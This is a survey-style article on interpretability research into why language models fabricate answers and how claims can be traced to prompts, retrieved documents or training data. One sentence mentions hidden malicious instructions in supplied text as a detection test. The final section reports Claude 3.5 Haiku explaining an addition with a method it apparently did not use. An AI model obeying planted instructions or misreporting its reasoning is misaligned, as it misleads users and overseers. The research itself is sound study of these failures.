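Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, Haiku continued with "Pickleball" and a definition of the game. This was a guess, much like DeepSeek-V3's response about Kalai's birthday. When the researchers asked in the chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku responded with an apology for not finding a definitive record of him.

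The graph for the apology shows two competing groups of features. One group, activated by the word "sport", pushes towards naming a sport. The other, which the researchers call "can't answer" features, outweighs it. These features are active when the assistant says it lacks information or questions the user's premise. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate the "can't answer" features directly, so the model declines by default in a chat. "Unknown name" features activate them further, and also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

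In the graph for Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the default "can't answer" features. Haiku then answers "Basketball".

This account suggests that a model could fabricate an answer when it recognises a name but doesn't have the fact, because recognising the name turns off its default refusal. To find an example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors, Haiku said that it could not confidently name one.

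The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson. For Karpathy, several of them were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The researchers then changed these features and others:

| Question | Usual answer | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport of Michael Batkin | Apology | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Sport of Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | Inhibit "known answer" | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
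| Sport of Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | Activate "unknown name" | Not enough to cause a refusal |
| Paper by Josh Batson | Apology | Activate "known answer" | An invented answer |
| Paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper by other people | Inhibit "known answer" and "known entity" strongly | Eventually a refusal |

The Batkin and Batson results are good evidence that these features help determine whether Haiku answers. The Karpathy result is harder to interpret. Inhibiting the features made Haiku refuse, which shows that they were suppressing the default refusal in this case too. It doesn't show that they were active by mistake, because inhibiting them also disturbed the correct answer about Jordan. The evidence of a mistake is that Haiku's original answer was wrong. The intervention also didn't lead Haiku to name a paper that Karpathy did write.

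The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers take this, and their failure to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, as signs that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also leave open whether the features reflect what information Haiku has actually stored. The features may only predict, from how familiar a name is, that Haiku will be able to answer.

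Obeso and colleagues' probes may work by responding to unfamiliarity. The Karpathy answer would be hard for a detector of that kind to catch, because the author and the title are both famous and only the link between them is false.

### Known and unknown entities in open models

Lindsey and colleagues built on an earlier finding in open-weight models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe the activations at one layer as a sum of a few features. If h is the list of activations for a token, the autoencoder approximates it as

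h ≈ b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Each v is a feature's direction, each a is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the difference between h and the approximation and the number of features with a strength above zero. The second penalty makes the network describe each token with few features, so a person is more likely to be able to tell what each one represents. Unlike the transcoder, a sparse autoencoder describes a layer's state and does not imitate how the model computes it.

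Ferrando and colleagues worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and used a public collection of autoencoders that covers every layer. They found the features as follows:

1. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked the model to complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by".
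2. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.
3. For each feature, they measured how often it was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names. The difference between the two shares is its separation score.
4. They gave each feature the lowest of its scores across the four types of entity, and picked the feature with the highest result. They did this once for known entities and once for unknown ones.

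A feature that recognises only films would fail the last step because it would score low on songs. The best features worked for all four types. For example, the "known" feature was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" feature was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best features were in the middle layers, and scores in the smaller model peaked at about layer 9. As expected, the "unknown" features were active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

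To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers steered the chat version of the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations:

h_new = h + αv

They steered the model at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn, and tested it on 100 questions about unknown entities. With the "unknown" direction added, the 2-billion-parameter model refused nearly all of them, whatever the type of entity. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction. For comparison, they also steered with ten randomly chosen features.

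For example, the model normally declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. When steered with the "known" direction, it responded that he was a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994. When steered with the "unknown" direction, it responded that it could not provide LeBron James's birthplace, which it had given before.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, but their features still changed when the chat model refused. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably reused an existing signal for familiar names instead of creating a new one. This fits the findings in Haiku, where the "can't answer" features depend on the chat format and the name-related features feed into them.

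The two sets of experiments do not fully agree. Activating "unknown name" features was not enough to stop Haiku answering about Jordan, while the "unknown" direction made Gemma refuse almost 100% of questions about entities it didn't know, which is an easier test than overriding a famous name. The steering was also very strong, with α chosen so that the added vector was about twice as long as the activations. Effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B, so they may be weaker still in the much larger models that most people use.

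A more serious gap is that the researchers dropped every entity about which the model got only one fact right, which removed many of the cases where a name is familiar but the details are mostly missing. This makes the features easier to find, but the strongest quantitative evidence for the mechanism therefore has little bearing on answers like the one about Karpathy.

### How familiarity affects what the model looks up

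Ferrando and colleagues also examined the attention patterns, which attribution graphs take as given. Each attention layer contains several heads, which move different kinds of information. In Gemma 2, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts about the entity from there to the position where the answer will appear.

These later heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and the difference was large in two heads in layers 18 and 20 of the smaller model. Steering with the "unknown" direction reduced attention to the name even for known entities, and steering with the "known" direction increased it. A random direction served as the comparison. So these directions affect how much of the stored information reaches the answer, as well as whether the model refuses.

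The researchers then tested whether other features could predict errors when a model does answer. They used an older chat model, Gemma 2B, and excluded its refusals. The best feature they found separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on statements that something is undisclosed or unknown, such as a news report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. Obeso and colleagues' trained probes achieved a much higher AUC on long answers, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison. However, a person can interpret this feature, and it shows that some sign of uncertainty can be present when the model answers wrongly.

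### Facts that are missing and facts that the model fails to use

The known-entity mechanism helps to explain why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it fails to recall the right fact. According to Ferrando and colleagues' summary, Yu and colleagues proposed two reasons for this failure in 2024. The MLPs in the lower layers may add too little information about the entity, or the upper layers may fail to pick out the right attribute from the information available.

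Later work makes it harder to assign each fault to a particular place in the model. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that several layers must process each fact before the model can access it. Several layers can also do the same job, so damage to one may have little effect. The distinction between a missing fact and a badly selected one still makes sense, but a display that attributed an error to "the lower layers" would be more precise than the evidence allows.

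*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes tasks in which the model wrote a wrong answer even though probes could recover the correct one from its activations. The paper calls these errors procedural and considers them different in kind from factual fabrication. *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) argues more broadly that models reliably detect uncertain inputs, but that this signal has too little influence on the output.

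This last claim partly conflicts with the Karpathy case. If Ruscio and Thompson are right, Haiku should have had a usable signal that it was uncertain about Karpathy's papers, but that signal did not affect its answer. On Lindsey and colleagues' account, the signal itself was wrong, because the "known answer" features were active when they should not have been. Both accounts could be partly true, since a model may have one signal for familiar names and another for whether it has found the particular fact. The feature that predicted errors in Gemma 2B suggests something like this. A fairly direct test would be to look for such a feature across many questions about obscure details of familiar people.

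### Noise and unfaithful summaries

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied how models process confusing input by feeding pure visual noise to an image model and training sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. Many of the features they found corresponded to recognisable things in real photographs, so the model was representing familiar concepts that the noise did not contain. Adding some of these features to the activations for ordinary images changed the labels the model gave those images.

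They then shuffled the words of ordinary text and gave the result to a small language model, Pythia-160m. Perhaps surprisingly, the shuffled text activated more concepts, or features, than normal text. Shuffling every word separately activated up to 81 more features per input, with the largest increase in layer 9. Shuffling longer stretches of words had less effect.

The link to fabrication comes from a separate experiment, in which Gemma 2B summarised 1,006 articles and another model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (fully hallucinated). The researchers then tried to predict each score from the features that the article alone had activated. Features from layer 11, the best layer, explained about 27% of the variation in scores between articles (R² = 0.271). They also predicted, with 73% accuracy, whether a summary would score above or below the median.

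Finally, they switched off the ten features in layer 11 that mattered most to the prediction. Among the 252 articles with the worst summaries, the average unfaithfulness score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. This is encouraging for such a small change, but most of the unfaithfulness remained. Some of the fall may also be due to chance, because examples chosen for their bad scores tend to improve on a second attempt if generation involves some randomness. Switching off ten random features on the same articles would show how much of the fall depends on the original ten.

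The summaries test a different kind of error from the questions about Batkin and Karpathy. A model that summarises an article wrongly adds to or changes facts it was given, whereas Haiku had to answer the questions from what it learned in training. Signs that an article is hard to summarise faithfully may have little to do with signs that a name is familiar. The link between the features and bad summaries may also not come from the model imposing concepts on noise, because the articles were not scrambled.

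### Drift towards the more common association

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Semantics Tracing* that common associations from training pull the model away from the meaning the prompt supports. In their example, a prompt describes Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur, but the model gives Elon Musk a much higher probability than Ganor. The description activates ideas that training text more often connects with Musk.

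Their method produces a map for each layer. It takes the activations at the position where the answer will appear and lists the words that fit them best. To draw an arrow from one word, v, to another, w, it replaces the part of the prompt that most supports v with an unrelated token and measures how much the probability of w falls:

strength(v → w) = P(w | original prompt) − P(w | altered prompt)

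Qwen3-0.6B misread a prompt about a river bank as one about a financial bank. The map at layer 15 centres on words such as "river" and "water", but by layers 23 and 27 it centres on "money" and "finance" instead.

To summarise the shift in one number, Bhatia and colleagues divide the retrieved words into those that fit the intended meaning and those that fit the competing one. Their contextual alignment score is

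CAS = (alignment with words that fit the intended meaning) / (alignment with all retrieved words)

Four models with 135 million to about 1 billion parameters answered Racing Thoughts, a set of questions in which a small cue determines how to read the prompt. The alignment score at the final layer correlated at −0.863 with the error rate, so lower alignment went with more wrong answers.

This correlation is less informative than it looks, because the final layer's activations directly determine the next token and so should point towards the wrong answer when the model is about to give it. Calculating the score also requires knowing which meaning is correct, so a researcher can use it to study a mistake but not to warn a user about an answer that nobody has checked. The drop in alignment at earlier layers, before the answer is settled, is more interesting evidence for drift.

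Bhatia and colleagues also had a language model score how faithful different methods' explanations were, meaning how well they matched what happened inside the model being explained. Explanations from their own method averaged 0.71 out of 1, against 0.59 for causal tracing, the next best. But the scoring model was given only the prompt, the answer, the correct label and the explanation, so it could check whether an explanation picked out the right cue but not whether it was faithful. The researchers warn that their maps can look more convincing than they should, and that the tests may not carry over to factual errors in long answers.

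Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, also attribute fabrications to frequent but false associations that outweigh true ones. Hu and colleagues used trap questions that led models to confuse two similar scientists, and the resulting errors look much the same in the output.

### Several kinds of error

Most of these accounts describe different errors, or different stages of the same error. In the Karpathy answer, the known-entity mechanism can explain why Haiku did not decline, and drift can explain why it named a famous deep learning paper. Lindsey and colleagues give the same informal explanation for the title, which is that once the model was committed to answering, it produced something plausible for a deep learning researcher.

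How often a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of question. A paper listed by MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, and due to appear at the EMNLP conference in October 2026, studies linear relations. A relation is linear when roughly the same simple calculation leads from any name to an answer, so the calculation can also produce an answer for an unknown name. Across 15 relations and four chat models, the models invented answers about unknown entities more often for the more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The researchers call this suggestive but not direct evidence for the mechanism.

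*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared Gemma 2 models' false answers on two sets of questions. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the problem was poor control over misleading associations rather than missing facts. On NQ-Open, a set of general factual questions, the internal pattern was different. A developer who wants to explain fabrications to users would need to identify the kind of error first, because a single explanation would be wrong for many of them.

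### Breaking an answer is easier than repairing it

Researchers often look for the source of an error with activation patching, which means copying the activations at one layer from one run of a model into another and checking whether the answer changes. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) uses this method to compare right and wrong answers to the same prompt. Akarlar ran each of 61 prompts 20 times on Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two right and two wrong answers, and the right and wrong runs usually diverged immediately after the first generated token.

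He then patched activations on eight of these prompts, with three trials each. Copying activations from a wrong run into a right one made up to 87.5% of the answers wrong, with the peak at layer 20. Copying from a right run into a wrong one corrected at most 33.3%, at layer 24. Rerunning the prompts without patching gave a right answer 10.4% of the time. Averaged over all layers, patching made 68.5% of right answers wrong and corrected 16.0% of wrong ones.

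Akarlar concludes that a model easily starts fabricating and is hard to correct once it has, and that repair needs changes at several steps. The evidence for needing several steps comes from very few trials. Patching layer 20 at one step repaired 12.5% of answers, and patching it at four steps repaired 33.3%. But elsewhere the paper gives 29.2% and 33.3% for patching the same layer at the same single step. With 24 trials, these percentages correspond to three, seven and eight repaired answers, so the apparent benefit of patching at more steps could be chance.

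The first part is more convincing, but it also needs a better comparison, because the control experiments all tested repairs. The model is usually wrong on these prompts anyway, so a control should measure how often a right run goes wrong when it receives activations from another right run. If that happens often, the fragility of right answers would explain much of the difference.

Larger models seem to be hard to repair too. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that patching any single layer in LLaMA-2 13B or Mistral 7B did not restore the correct answer. The paper leaves open whether the relevant computation is spread over many components or sits in one place that this method cannot detect. The finding that several layers share the retrieval of each fact favours the first explanation.

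This affects what a trace can prove. If damaging a layer makes a right answer wrong, the layer is necessary for the right answer, but a fabrication may start elsewhere. Turning a wrong answer into a right one would be stronger evidence of where the fabrication starts. In the Karpathy case, inhibiting the features replaced a false answer with a refusal, which falls between these two results. A refusal is still better for a user who would otherwise cite the wrong paper.

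### Explaining the Karpathy answer to a user

A user who asks for a paper by Karpathy doesn't need to see an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues found that their raw graphs were of little use without an interactive interface, and even the interface takes time to learn. A short message could convey the main finding:

> The model recognised Andrej Karpathy's name, which can lead it to answer even when it lacks information about his papers. It's worth checking the title before you use it.

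The interventions support the first two sentences reasonably well for Haiku. They would not support the message "The model does not know any of Karpathy's papers", because the researchers did not test whether Haiku could name one under other conditions. The researchers already knew that the title was wrong, and they used the graph to explain the error rather than to detect it.

If the message appeared whenever the "known answer" features were active, it would also cast doubt on many true answers about famous people. The features were active for Michael Jordan too, for example, and there Haiku's answer was correct. They were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so their strength might help separate false answers from true ones, but two names are far too few to set a cut-off. The message would be more useful as an explanation of a likely error, shown after a separate check, such as a search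 for who wrote the paper, had found a problem.

Explaining every answer this way would require automation, because an expert needs one to two hours per graph and gets a clear result for about a quarter of prompts. A company could instead have experts study common kinds of error in advance, and then monitor a few relevant features during use, which would take about as little computation as running a probe. The company would have to repeat some of this work when the model changed. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which traces facts in Gemma 2 2B, found that a transcoder quickly becomes less accurate as researchers edit more facts in the model, so the paper edits only one fact at a time. A commercial update changes far more, so the company would probably have to train a new transcoder and test again whether "known answer" features still suppress the refusal.

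## Tracing a claim to the prompt, the retrieved documents or the training data

A trace of features can help explain why Haiku named the wrong paper for Karpathy, but it doesn't give the user a source to check. Source attribution is meant to provide one by linking a statement to text in the prompt, a retrieved document or the training data. The prompt is the easiest of these to investigate because anyone who runs the model can delete part of it and see how the answer changes.

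### Deleting parts of the prompt

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turn such deletions into a score for each sentence of the supplied text:

1. Split the text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them and compute the probability p that the model would still give the original answer. Repeat this with other random selections.
3. Convert each p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds can take any value, so a linear model fits them better than it fits probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1.
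4. Fit the linear model log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where v is 1 for a source that was kept and 0 for one that was deleted.
5. Use the weights w as the scores.

Suppose a museum's web page has three sentences: "The museum opened in 1931. A fire closed the east wing in 1958. The café serves lunch until three." A user asks when the museum opened, and the model answers "1958". Four random deletions might give these invented results:

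| Sentences kept | Probability of "1958" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Fire, café | 0.73 | 1 |
| Opening, café | 0.018 | −4 |
| Fire | 0.73 | 1 |
| Opening, fire | 0.50 | 0 |

With b = −3, the weights that fit all four rows are 4 for the fire, −1 for the opening and 0 for the café. The model apparently used the date of the fire as the date of the opening. A display that put the fire sentence next to the answer would let the reader spot the mistake immediately.

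Real documents are longer, and calculating a probability for every possible deletion would take far too much computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

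A simpler method, leave-one-out, deletes one sentence at a time and would need 98 runs for the same text. It also fails when two sentences give the same fact, because deleting either one leaves the other in place, so both appear irrelevant. Deleting random sets of sentences sometimes removes both, so each should get some of the credit.

Leave-one-out requires many more model runs when researchers trace individual words. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) studies the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The number of runs needed to test every word of this reasoning against every word before it grows with the square of the reasoning's length. The paper therefore also uses a test that needs fewer runs, which removes each prompt word once and measures the effect on the whole response.

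To evaluate ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the statement fell. They also checked whether its weights predicted the effects of new random deletions. They tested two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and text similarity. Attention weights came close for Llama but did poorly for Phi-3, so a display that highlights text by attention weight could mislead users of some models.

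The scores can also help catch errors. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B the top-scoring sentences and prompted it to check whether its own answer followed from them. This separated right answers from wrong ones much better than checking against the whole text. In another test, they hid malicious instructions in the supplied text, and ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

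ContextCite works without access to a model's activations, but it needs the probability of a chosen answer under altered prompts, which many commercial APIs don't provide. A company without these probabilities could generate the answer many times after each deletion from the prompt and count how often the original statement recurs, but this would take much more computation.

### The document or the model's stored knowledge

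Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model can still contradict a correct document if its training favors a different answer. ContextCite would give every sentence in the document a low score for such an answer, but it wouldn't show what happened inside the model.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's activations to try to measure the influence of the prompt and of stored knowledge separately. It relies on the common simplification that attention heads bring in information from the prompt while the MLPs supply stored knowledge.

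The method selects the 10% of the document's tokens that an attention head attends to most and averages their final-layer activations. The external context score is the cosine similarity between this average and the final-layer activations of the token the model is currently generating. The score is high when the model attends to a passage and produces something similar in meaning.

The parametric knowledge score measures the use of stored knowledge by how much an MLP changes the model's prediction of the next token. It is the distance (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) between the next-token probabilities computed from the activations just before the MLP and those computed from the activations just after it.

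In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on truthful answers than on answers with fabrications. The later MLPs had higher knowledge scores on the fabricated ones. The analysis suggests that the model usually attended to the right passage but lost the information while generating the answer. A message telling users that the model "ignored the document" would therefore often be wrong.

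To detect fabrication, the researchers add up the knowledge scores of selected MLPs and subtract the context scores of selected heads, mostly heads that tend to copy text:

H = α Σ (knowledge scores) − β Σ (context scores)

The ReDeEP paper compares its method with more than a dozen existing detectors on RAGTruth, which people annotated by hand, and on Dolly (AC), a set of tasks with accurate documents. The table gives AUCs for whole answers, using the better of ReDeEP's two versions in each case.

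| Model | RAGTruth, best other method | RAGTruth, ReDeEP | Dolly (AC), best other method | Dolly (AC), ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The gains on RAGTruth are small, and picking the better version slightly overstates ReDeEP's performance. The three models are also old. Still, unlike most detectors, ReDeEP gives a score that suggests why the error occurred.

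Sun and colleagues also tested whether these components cause fabrication. Adding noise to the copying heads, or amplifying the selected MLPs, lowered the probability of truthful answers more than changing other components did. They found stronger evidence when they tried to reduce fabrication by strengthening the copying heads and weakening the MLPs on suspicious tokens. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

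A detector can score well without comparing the answer with the document. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* tested probes on false answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for the test. A probe that read only the answer did almost as well as one that also read the question and the document. The answer-only probe may be detecting how Gemini writes false answers. The paper's test takes little effort, and anyone who sells a "checked against your documents" label could run it on their own detector.

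### Evidence from the wrong part of the context

ReDeEP flags answers that depend too little on the document. The museum answer instead depends heavily on a real sentence but applies the date to the wrong event. This is misattributed grounding, where the evidence exists in the context but belongs to another passage, person, event or time. ReDeEP's context score could be high for such an answer, so the detector might well miss it.

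*SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fabricated passages, lists this fault as its own category among the errors that detectors missed. Its examples include merging two separate cases and applying facts about one entity to another.

In long conversations, the misplaced evidence is often out of date. Suppose a user asks for a Tuesday table, then changes it to Thursday, but the assistant still books Tuesday. *Tokengeist* (2026), a method for tracing such errors to earlier turns, calls this a stale-context error. It also traces cases where the model distorts a value that a tool returned. According to the paper, an ideal trace would separate the context that produced the wrong action from the evidence for the right one, but the latter is harder to recover.

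A user needs both. In the museum example, the weight of −1 happens to identify the sentence with the correct date, because that sentence made "1958" less likely. If the model had not used that sentence, its weight would have been zero, the same as that of the sentence about the café.

*Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025) found that models tend to overlook information that comes later in the context, and that models which reason before answering use the context even less. Corrections usually come late in a conversation, so the tendency to overlook later information could make stale-context errors more common.

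### Errors that don't come from the prompt

Searching the prompt for the source of an error doesn't help when the model lacks the fact. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) distinguishes errors picked up from the prompt from failures to recall a fact by comparing five pairs of models matched for size and training data. In each pair, one model (Pythia) uses attention and the other (Mamba) doesn't. The Mamba models were no better at recalling facts, but they adopted misleading statements from the prompt less often. Attention therefore seems to help errors spread from the prompt, while failures of recall have another cause.

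The paper also tested three chat models on obscure questions that they could rarely answer correctly. Replacing the first error in an answer halved the number of errors that followed, even when the replacement was false. A fabrication can thus come from an earlier sentence in the same answer. ContextCite could check for this if it also treated those earlier sentences as sources.

### Exact matches in the training data

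If a statement depends on neither the prompt nor the earlier answer, the training data is the remaining place to look. The simplest method is to search that data for the same words. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public.

Searching the training data for text from an answer requires an index built in advance, because scanning trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long. A suffix array, for example, lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. This takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions. The software can then show the longest or most distinctive parts of the answer that appear word for word in the training data,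 along with the documents that contain them.

Searches are fast but require a lot of storage. Each position in a trillion-token text takes at least five bytes to record, so the list of positions alone fills at least five terabytes. The main obstacle, though, is that few developers publish their training text.

Users might also overestimate what an exact match shows. "Andrej Karpathy" and "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" both appear in many documents, so a search could return a real source for each half of Haiku's false answer. Only a document that attributes the paper to Karpathy would support the whole answer.

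True statements can lack an exact match because models don't store only verbatim text. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes research on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces together a memory from passages that partly overlap. Searching by meaning finds more of these passages. *HART* (2026) takes passages that people have already marked as fabricated, adds the surrounding words and retrieves the most similar text from a collection of evidence. This kind of search can find reworded text, but a similar passage is weaker evidence than an exact match that the model learned anything from it.

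Even with full access, the training data may not explain an error. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorts fabricated facts into three types according to what the data contained:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was there.
- **Type B:** a false version was there, or a true one that the model took out of context.
- **Type C:** neither was there, and the model overgeneralised.

The data can contain both a correct and a false version of a fact. For example, news reports give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii, while conspiracy sites give it as Kenya. A display can show the misleading document for a type B error, but for type A it can show only a document that the model failed to use, and for type C it has nothing to show.

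### Influence functions

Finding a document in the training data doesn't prove that it affected the answer. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. ContextCite's linear model comes from earlier work that did something similar for training examples. Each random deletion in that work requires training a new model, which isn't feasible for large models.

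Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They calculate how the probability of an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more:

influence(z) ≈ ∇log P(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log P(z)

Here z is the training document and ∇ is the gradient, which lists how much each of the model's parameters affects a quantity. The influence tends to be high if a small change to the parameters would make both the document and the answer more probable. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters, and its inverse adjusts for some parameters being easier to change than others. A document can have high influence even if it shares no words with the answer.

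For a model with 8 billion parameters, the matrix H has 64 billion billion entries, so nobody can compute it in full. Researchers approximate it, as Grosse and colleagues did when they applied influence functions to large language models in 2023. Scoring every document also requires running the model forwards and backwards over the whole training set, which takes about as much computation as one pass of training. Researchers would therefore first narrow the search to a few promising documents, and could miss an influential one that looks unrelated.

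The estimate also describes the effect of a small change in a document's weight, which may differ from the effect of removing the document. A common fact usually appears in many training documents, so removing any one of them would change little. A list of the "most influential" documents for such a fact may therefore mislead the user about how much any one of them mattered.

Calculating influence functions requires the model's parameters as well as its training text. Developers have both, and so does anyone who works with a fully open model such as OLMo. If an open-weight model's training data is private, outsiders can use neither exact matching nor influence functions.

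### Phrases that pull the answer the wrong way

Some fabrications come from the prompt and the training data together. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Training text often connects short distances with walking, and "50 metres" affects the answer more than "car wash" does.

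They formalise this as a competition between two associations. Under their assumptions,

P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≳ f(misleading) / f(relevant)

where f is how often each association occurs in the training data. If the misleading association is ten times as common, the wrong answer should be at least about ten times as probable. The strongest assumption is that the rest of the prompt does nothing to favour one association over the other. The researchers acknowledge that this fails when a model has learned how the two cues interact.

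Four commercial models answered 500 everyday questions of this kind, with error rates of 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. The results show that misleading cues can cause errors. But the cues came from a database of people's word associations, so the results don't test the predicted ratio against counts in the training data.

Sun, Gai and colleagues, in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, search directly for the phrase in the prompt that causes a false answer. They call it a subsequence, meaning tokens from the prompt in their original order, possibly with gaps. Their method randomly varies the rest of the prompt and finds the subsequence that keeps producing the false answer. If "50 metres" led to "walk" in many different prompts, it would be a likely cause. They report that the method identified causes better than standard attribution techniques and that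 its results agreed with the model's training corpus.

A system could show users this finding in a short message, such as "The phrase '50 metres' strongly influenced this answer." The randomised prompts support that claim without access to the training data. Adding that the model learned the association from frequent examples would require counting those examples in the training data.

### Citations that support a claim and citations that caused it

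Most citations in chatbot answers are meant to point to text that supports a statement, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call corroborative attribution. These traces are contributive attribution, which finds the text that caused the model to make the statement. The fire sentence caused the answer "1958" but doesn't support it. Conversely, a model may answer from its training and then cite a web page that supports the answer but didn't help produce it.

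Readers can verify a fact if they have a source that supports it, but to fix an error, a developer needs to know what caused it. Support is also easier to check than cause, because a person can read the cited page and decide whether it backs the claim. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a paper on medical question answering, notes that RAG alone doesn't guarantee support. A model can stay within the retrieved documents but blend several of them without marking which document each claim came from.

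*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) measured how often models that answer questions about images also cite the right evidence. In one condition, they answered 58.7% of questions correctly, but only about 15% of those correct answers came with correct evidence (9.0% of all questions). A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it cited evidence. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 69.3% of questions correctly and Qwen3.6-27B 73.6%, but their F1 scores for evidence, which fall when a model misses evidence or cites the wrong items, were 0.35 and 0.65.

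In the same experiments, the models received parts of the image at different times, which gives unusually clear evidence about what caused an answer. Across the visual conditions, the models gave 39.3% of their correct answers before the required evidence had arrived, so that evidence can't have caused those answers, even if a model cited it afterwards.

These rates may not carry over to text, where a citation usually points to a whole page or passage instead of part of an image. But *Ref-Long* (2025), which tested whether models can identify the relevant documents in a long context, also found significant shortcomings in all 13 models, including GPT-4o.

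### What a missing or matching source tells the user

If a tool finds no source for a statement, the model may have invented the statement or learned it from differently worded text, or the tool may have searched the wrong collection. Suppose 20% of statements are fabricated, and the tool finds no source for 80% of the fabricated ones and 40% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 statements, the tool would find no source for 160 fabricated ones and 320 true ones. A statement with no source found would therefore have a 33% chance of being fabricated, up from 20%.

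A match between an answer and a source doesn't prove that the answer came from that source either. *GT-FENG* (2026) considers wrong answers that match a rule for another place or time. If a model gives the wrong tax rate for a country, its answer may equal both last year's rate and a neighbouring country's current rate. The paper proves that no method given only the question, the answer and the list of rules can determine which of the two the model used. If the rules were in the prompt, deleting or changing one of them could help.

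An answer that matches its source can still be false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small RAG models passages with a false name or other entity planted in them. Of the 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted falsehood, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were correct. An attribution tool could correctly link the first group, about 1,400 answers, to the passages, but a user who saw the links would have no reason to doubt those answers without checking the passages against another source.

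## Asking the model to explain its answer and checking the explanation

Most users have no attribution tool, but they can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, how sure it is, or which details it guessed. The chatbot generates its reply one token at a time, just as it generated the answer, so the reply can contain fabrications too. An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that the reasons it gives played no part in producing the answer, even if the reasons are sound and the answer is correct.

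### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

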